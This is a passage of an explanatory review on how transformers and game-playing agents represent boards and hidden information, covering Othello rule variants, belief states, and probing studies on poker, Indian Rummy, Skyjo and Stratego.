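A network that represented only the Othello board would assign D1 zero probability. To predict well, a network needs some information about a board where D4 is still black, even if the game turns out to be Othello.

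### What the two boards share

For each pair of games, Chawla and colleagues trained one network on 20 million sequences from each game. They then trained a separate linear probe for each game on that network's activations and compared the probes' directions.

The directions for Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Othello and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after the researchers rotated one set of directions to fit the other as closely as possible. Such a rotation makes even random directions more similar, but only to 0.68.

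The directions for Othello and NoMidFlip differ mostly on squares where the two boards often disagree. In layer 8, the probability of disagreement explains 95% of the variation across squares in how similar the directions are, compared with 35% in layer 5. The directions for "empty" are nearly identical, as expected, because filled squares stay filled in both games. This pair of games therefore cannot show how a network represents a disc that is present under one set of rules and missing under another.

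DelFlank removes discs from the board, so checking which moves have appeared is not enough to find the empty squares, as it is in Othello. A network trained only on DelFlank moves still predicts almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uniform guessing. Linear probes also read the board accurately. So a transformer can learn from moves alone that a disc has left the board. The study does not examine how it does this, or whether it keeps any record of the removed disc.

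Experiments that used Nanda and colleagues' method to change or erase discs in the network's representation support the idea of a shared record. Directions from the Othello probe worked almost as well in the other game as directions from that game's own probe, even for DelFlank.

Another variant, Iago, keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the tokens for the squares. The probe directions for the two games have a similarity of only 0.03, but a rotation raises it to 0.98. Applying a single rotation to the activations at any layer but the last also turns the network's Othello predictions into nearly perfect Iago predictions. The network's representation of the board therefore has much the same structure whichever tokens stand for the squares.

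### How the network infers the rules

If Black answers D2 with C4, the game must be Othello. Chawla and colleagues trained probes to read the probability of each game from the activations. The probes did no better in layers 1 to 4 than one that received only the list of moves, but they were about 90% accurate in layers 5 to 8. After a move that only Othello allows, the probes' estimate shifted towards Othello most reliably in layers 5 and 6, though less reliably in long games.

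The researchers traced most of this signal to a chain made up of the layer 4 MLP, one attention head in layer 5 and the layer 5 MLP. After a move that settles which game it is, the layer 4 MLP pushes the record of each square where the boards differ towards its state in the correct game. The push averages 2.16 on these squares and is close to zero elsewhere.

To test whether the chain affects predictions, they changed its output on sequences that were still legal in both games. They then measured how much of the total probability on moves legal in only one game went to Othello's moves. This share was 48% without a change, 68% when they pushed the chain towards Othello, and 1% when they pushed it towards NoMidFlip. The same procedure on another head in layer 5 had no effect.

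Switching the chain off did little harm overall. The network still put 96.4% of its probability on legal moves, down from 99.9%. But the probability it gave to moves that are legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. The chain matters mainly in the few positions where the games allow different moves.

### Two boards, a mixture, or one board and an estimate

After the move D2, the network could represent two boards, one with D4 white and the other with D4 black. It could also represent a single board on which D4 is half white and half black, or only the Othello board along with an estimate of which game is being played.

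The last option fits the results least well. On sequences that are legal in both games, the NoMidFlip probe can still read squares where the boards differ, most accurately in layer 5, although its accuracy falls as the game goes on. Adding a signal for NoMidFlip in layer 5 made NoMidFlip moves more likely but hardly changed how well the probe read the NoMidFlip board, even on those squares. If the network had held one board and switched it to suit its estimate of the rules, the probe should have read the NoMidFlip board more accurately after this change.

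Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network maintains both boards and changes their relative weight. Their data support the view that information about both is available before the network chooses its moves. But most of the record is shared and the additional information concerns the disputed squares, so the network does not hold two complete copies.

It is harder to tell whether a network stores two separate boards or a mixture of them. If D4 is the only disputed square, the two are equivalent. They differ if two squares are disputed, both white in Othello and both black in NoMidFlip. Two separate boards allow only those two combinations, but a network that stored an independent 50% chance for each square would also allow one white and one black disc, which is impossible in either game. The probes read each square separately, so they cannot tell these cases apart. A better test would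 use positions in which some move is legal only if one disputed square is white and the other black. A network with independent probabilities should give that move some weight.

DelFlank is different because its sequences rarely look like Othello for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Othello at move 5, and 19 at move 10. A sequence that is legal in both games after that is almost certainly Othello, so tracking a DelFlank board would hardly ever improve the prediction. On such sequences, the DelFlank probe's accuracy in layer 5 was about 67%, compared with 99% for the Othello probe. It seems that the network processes these sequences as Othello and its representation of the DelFlank board degrades.

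The 67% may overstate how much of the DelFlank board the network still represents, because the score seems to include squares where both boards agree. The most relevant squares hold a disc in Othello but are empty in DelFlank because the disc was removed. Scoring these squares separately would show whether the network represents the discs as absent at all while it predicts Othello moves.

Adding a signal for DelFlank in layer 2 partly restored the lost board. The probe's accuracy in layer 5 rose from 67.1% to 77.4%, and DelFlank moves became much more likely. Adding the same signal in layer 5 had almost no effect, presumably because it came too late for the network to rebuild the board. In Baldwin's experiment, Othello-GPT similarly rebuilt part of its board after an early edit to the signal for whose turn it was.

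Whether a network represents a board that may not be the actual one thus seems to depend on how useful that representation was in training. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found a similar pattern in agents that could not see the full state of their environment. During training, their activations carried more information about hidden facts that mattered for choosing actions, and less about facts that did not.

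All the MetaOthello results come from networks with the same architecture, each trained in a single run on an equal mixture of two games. If the second game were rarer, the network might stop representing its board sooner.

### A low probability is not a missing card

When cards are hidden, there are usually too many possibilities to keep a separate board for each. The standard alternative is a belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a probability distribution over the hidden states that could have produced the data.

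In a game with three cards, an ace, a king and a queen, one player holds the king and the opponent holds one of the other two. The opponent always bets with the ace but bets only a third of the time with the queen. Before the bet, the ace and the queen each have a probability of 50%. A bet is three times as likely with the ace, so afterwards the ace has a probability of 75% and the queen 25%.

Calling costs one chip and wins the three in the pot if the opponent holds the queen:

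| What the player with the king has learned | Ace | Queen | Average gain from calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent has bet | 75% | 25% | 0.25 · 3 − 0.75 · 1 = 0 |
| The opponent has bet and does not hold the ace | 0% | 100% | 3 |

A network that represents the ace as absent gives it a probability of zero. After the bet alone, the network should represent only a 25% chance that the ace is missing. A weak probe signal for the ace in that position shows only that the network is uncertain about the card.

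Nor does a belief require the network to represent each alternative in detail. A represented alternative, such as the opponent holding the queen, would include its consequences, for instance that the king wins. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, give a short proof that, if everyone's strategy is fixed, the probability of any future event is a weighted sum over the possible states:

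- P(event | history) = Σ b(s) · v(s)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s, and v(s) is the probability of the event if s is the actual state. The average gain from calling has the same form, with values of −1 for the ace and 3 for the queen. A network could learn these two values in training and combine them with its belief, without working out either situation during the game. Good betting therefore does not show that the network represents a specific hand that the opponent may not hold.

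Hands with several cards raise the same problem as the disputed squares. Suppose the opponent holds either ace-king or queen-jack, with equal probability. Each of the four cards then has a 50% probability of being in the hand. The probabilities would be the same if the two possible hands were ace-queen and king-jack, so a probe that gives one probability per card cannot distinguish these beliefs.

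Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers learn belief states, using artificial sequences for which they could calculate the correct belief at every step. A linear map from the residual stream recovered these beliefs closely. One process that generated the sequences has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. When the researchers combined all layers, distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). A transformer can therefore represent differences between beliefs before they affect its next prediction. A poker network that did the same would track likely hands even when the next action is obvious.

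Sudoku falls between a belief and a single board. In addition to probes for digits already present, Kniazev and Fijalkow trained 729 probes for whether each digit is still possible in each cell. In the middle layers, these made almost no errors. So if a cell could still hold a 3 or a 7, the network represents both, although only one is correct. However, it may represent a digit as possible only in the sense that nothing rules it out. Probe directions for the same digit in two cells that share a row and box had a similarity of 0.89 in layer 3, falling to 0.56 in layer 8. This would fit a network that starts from shared signals for the digits present in the row and box, and treats a digit as possible where those signals are missing.

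### What probes find in card games

Kamel and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to fill in parts cut from the records of more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. They then trained probes to read the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a small nonlinear network about 98%. The probes typically chose among four partly balanced classes, so guessing would score somewhere around 25%.

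The rank of a hand can be determined from cards that appear in the text, so this result does not concern hidden information. The nonlinear probe did best in the early layers, so it may have computed much of the answer itself from the cards. The researchers do not report results for an untrained network, which would help check this.

A second probe estimated equity, a hand's chance of winning, from records that showed only one player's private cards. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated values and explained about 35% of the variation. The probe could do fairly well from the visible cards alone, because a pair of aces is strong against almost any hand, although equity also depends on what the opponents might hold. Kamel and colleagues describe editing the activations along probe directions as part of their approach but report no results from such edits.

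In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) looked for representations of hidden cards in an agent that plays Indian Rummy. Each player holds 13 cards and on each turn draws one from a face-down deck or an open pile, then discards one. A linear probe on the agent's last shared layer gives each of the 52 cards a score for being in the opponent's hand. The baseline assigns equal probability to every card not known to be elsewhere.

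| Method | AUC | Share of the hand among the 13 highest-scoring cards |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Counting unseen cards | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

The probe finds about six of the opponent's 13 cards, compared with about five for the baseline. Mohan infers that the network draws on what the opponent has picked up and discarded. The network may not need to infer much, though, because its input lists the cards that the opponent has taken from the open pile. Those cards must still be in the opponent's hand unless the opponent has since discarded them. The probe's one additional card could come from this list alone, which the baseline ignores. A fairer baseline would include those cards. Mohan also made no edits to test whether the agent uses this information.

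In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did make such edits. They had three open language models play a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting. A linear probe predicted an opponent's card better than random guessing, always choosing the most common card, or asking the models directly. In another game, the researchers checked that their probes found more than the raw observations in the prompt. They do not report this check for poker, where the probe might mainly be relying on bet sizes.

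They then pushed the activations towards a higher card for the opponent. If the model uses its belief about the opponent's card to bet, its bets should move closer to those it makes when the opponent really has a high card. For gpt-oss-20B, this happened in only about half of the trials, which is no better than chance. The comparison is imperfect because an opponent with a high card also bets differently, while the edited model still had the old bets in its prompt. Even so, these edits had much less effect than most of the board edits in Othello and chess.

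The decoded beliefs also became less consistent as a hand went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that the latest action justified. In the three-card example, a bet should triple the odds of the ace against the queen. In the larger game, the correlation between actual and justified changes fell below half its initial value by the third turn.

The evidence is weaker still from Skyjo, a game in which players try to collect low cards and many cards lie face down. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) compared a standard agent with one that had also learned to predict the winner and the final ranking, using linear probes to estimate the total value of the face-down cards. For the standard agent, the probes did no better than always guessing the average. For the other agent, they explained 7.6% of the variation in the total for its own face-down cards and 16.8% for the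 opponent's.

These scores are surprisingly low. A Skyjo card is worth about five points on average, so the number of face-down cards alone should give a rough estimate of their total, and probes could read that number well from both agents. The poor results may reflect a problem with the probes as well as a lack of information in the network. They also apply only to the total, which many different sets of cards could produce.

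No published study seems to have probed the networks that play Stratego, Hanabi or blind forms of chess. The closest work is *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), which presents the Stratego program Ataraxos. In Stratego, players can see where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are. Ataraxos has a separate belief network, trained on the true identities of the hidden pieces. This network predicts the identities one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so unlike the probes in the rummy study, it can represent which combinations are likely.

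The researchers trained this network to produce beliefs, so its success does not show that the network choosing the moves also forms beliefs. A probe of the same design on the move network's activations could test whether it does. If this probe recovered likely combinations of pieces better than the same probe trained on the visible board and the record of moves, the move network would probably have inferred something about which armies are possible. Editing one piece's identity should then change the predicted identities of the others, because an army has a limited number of each type.
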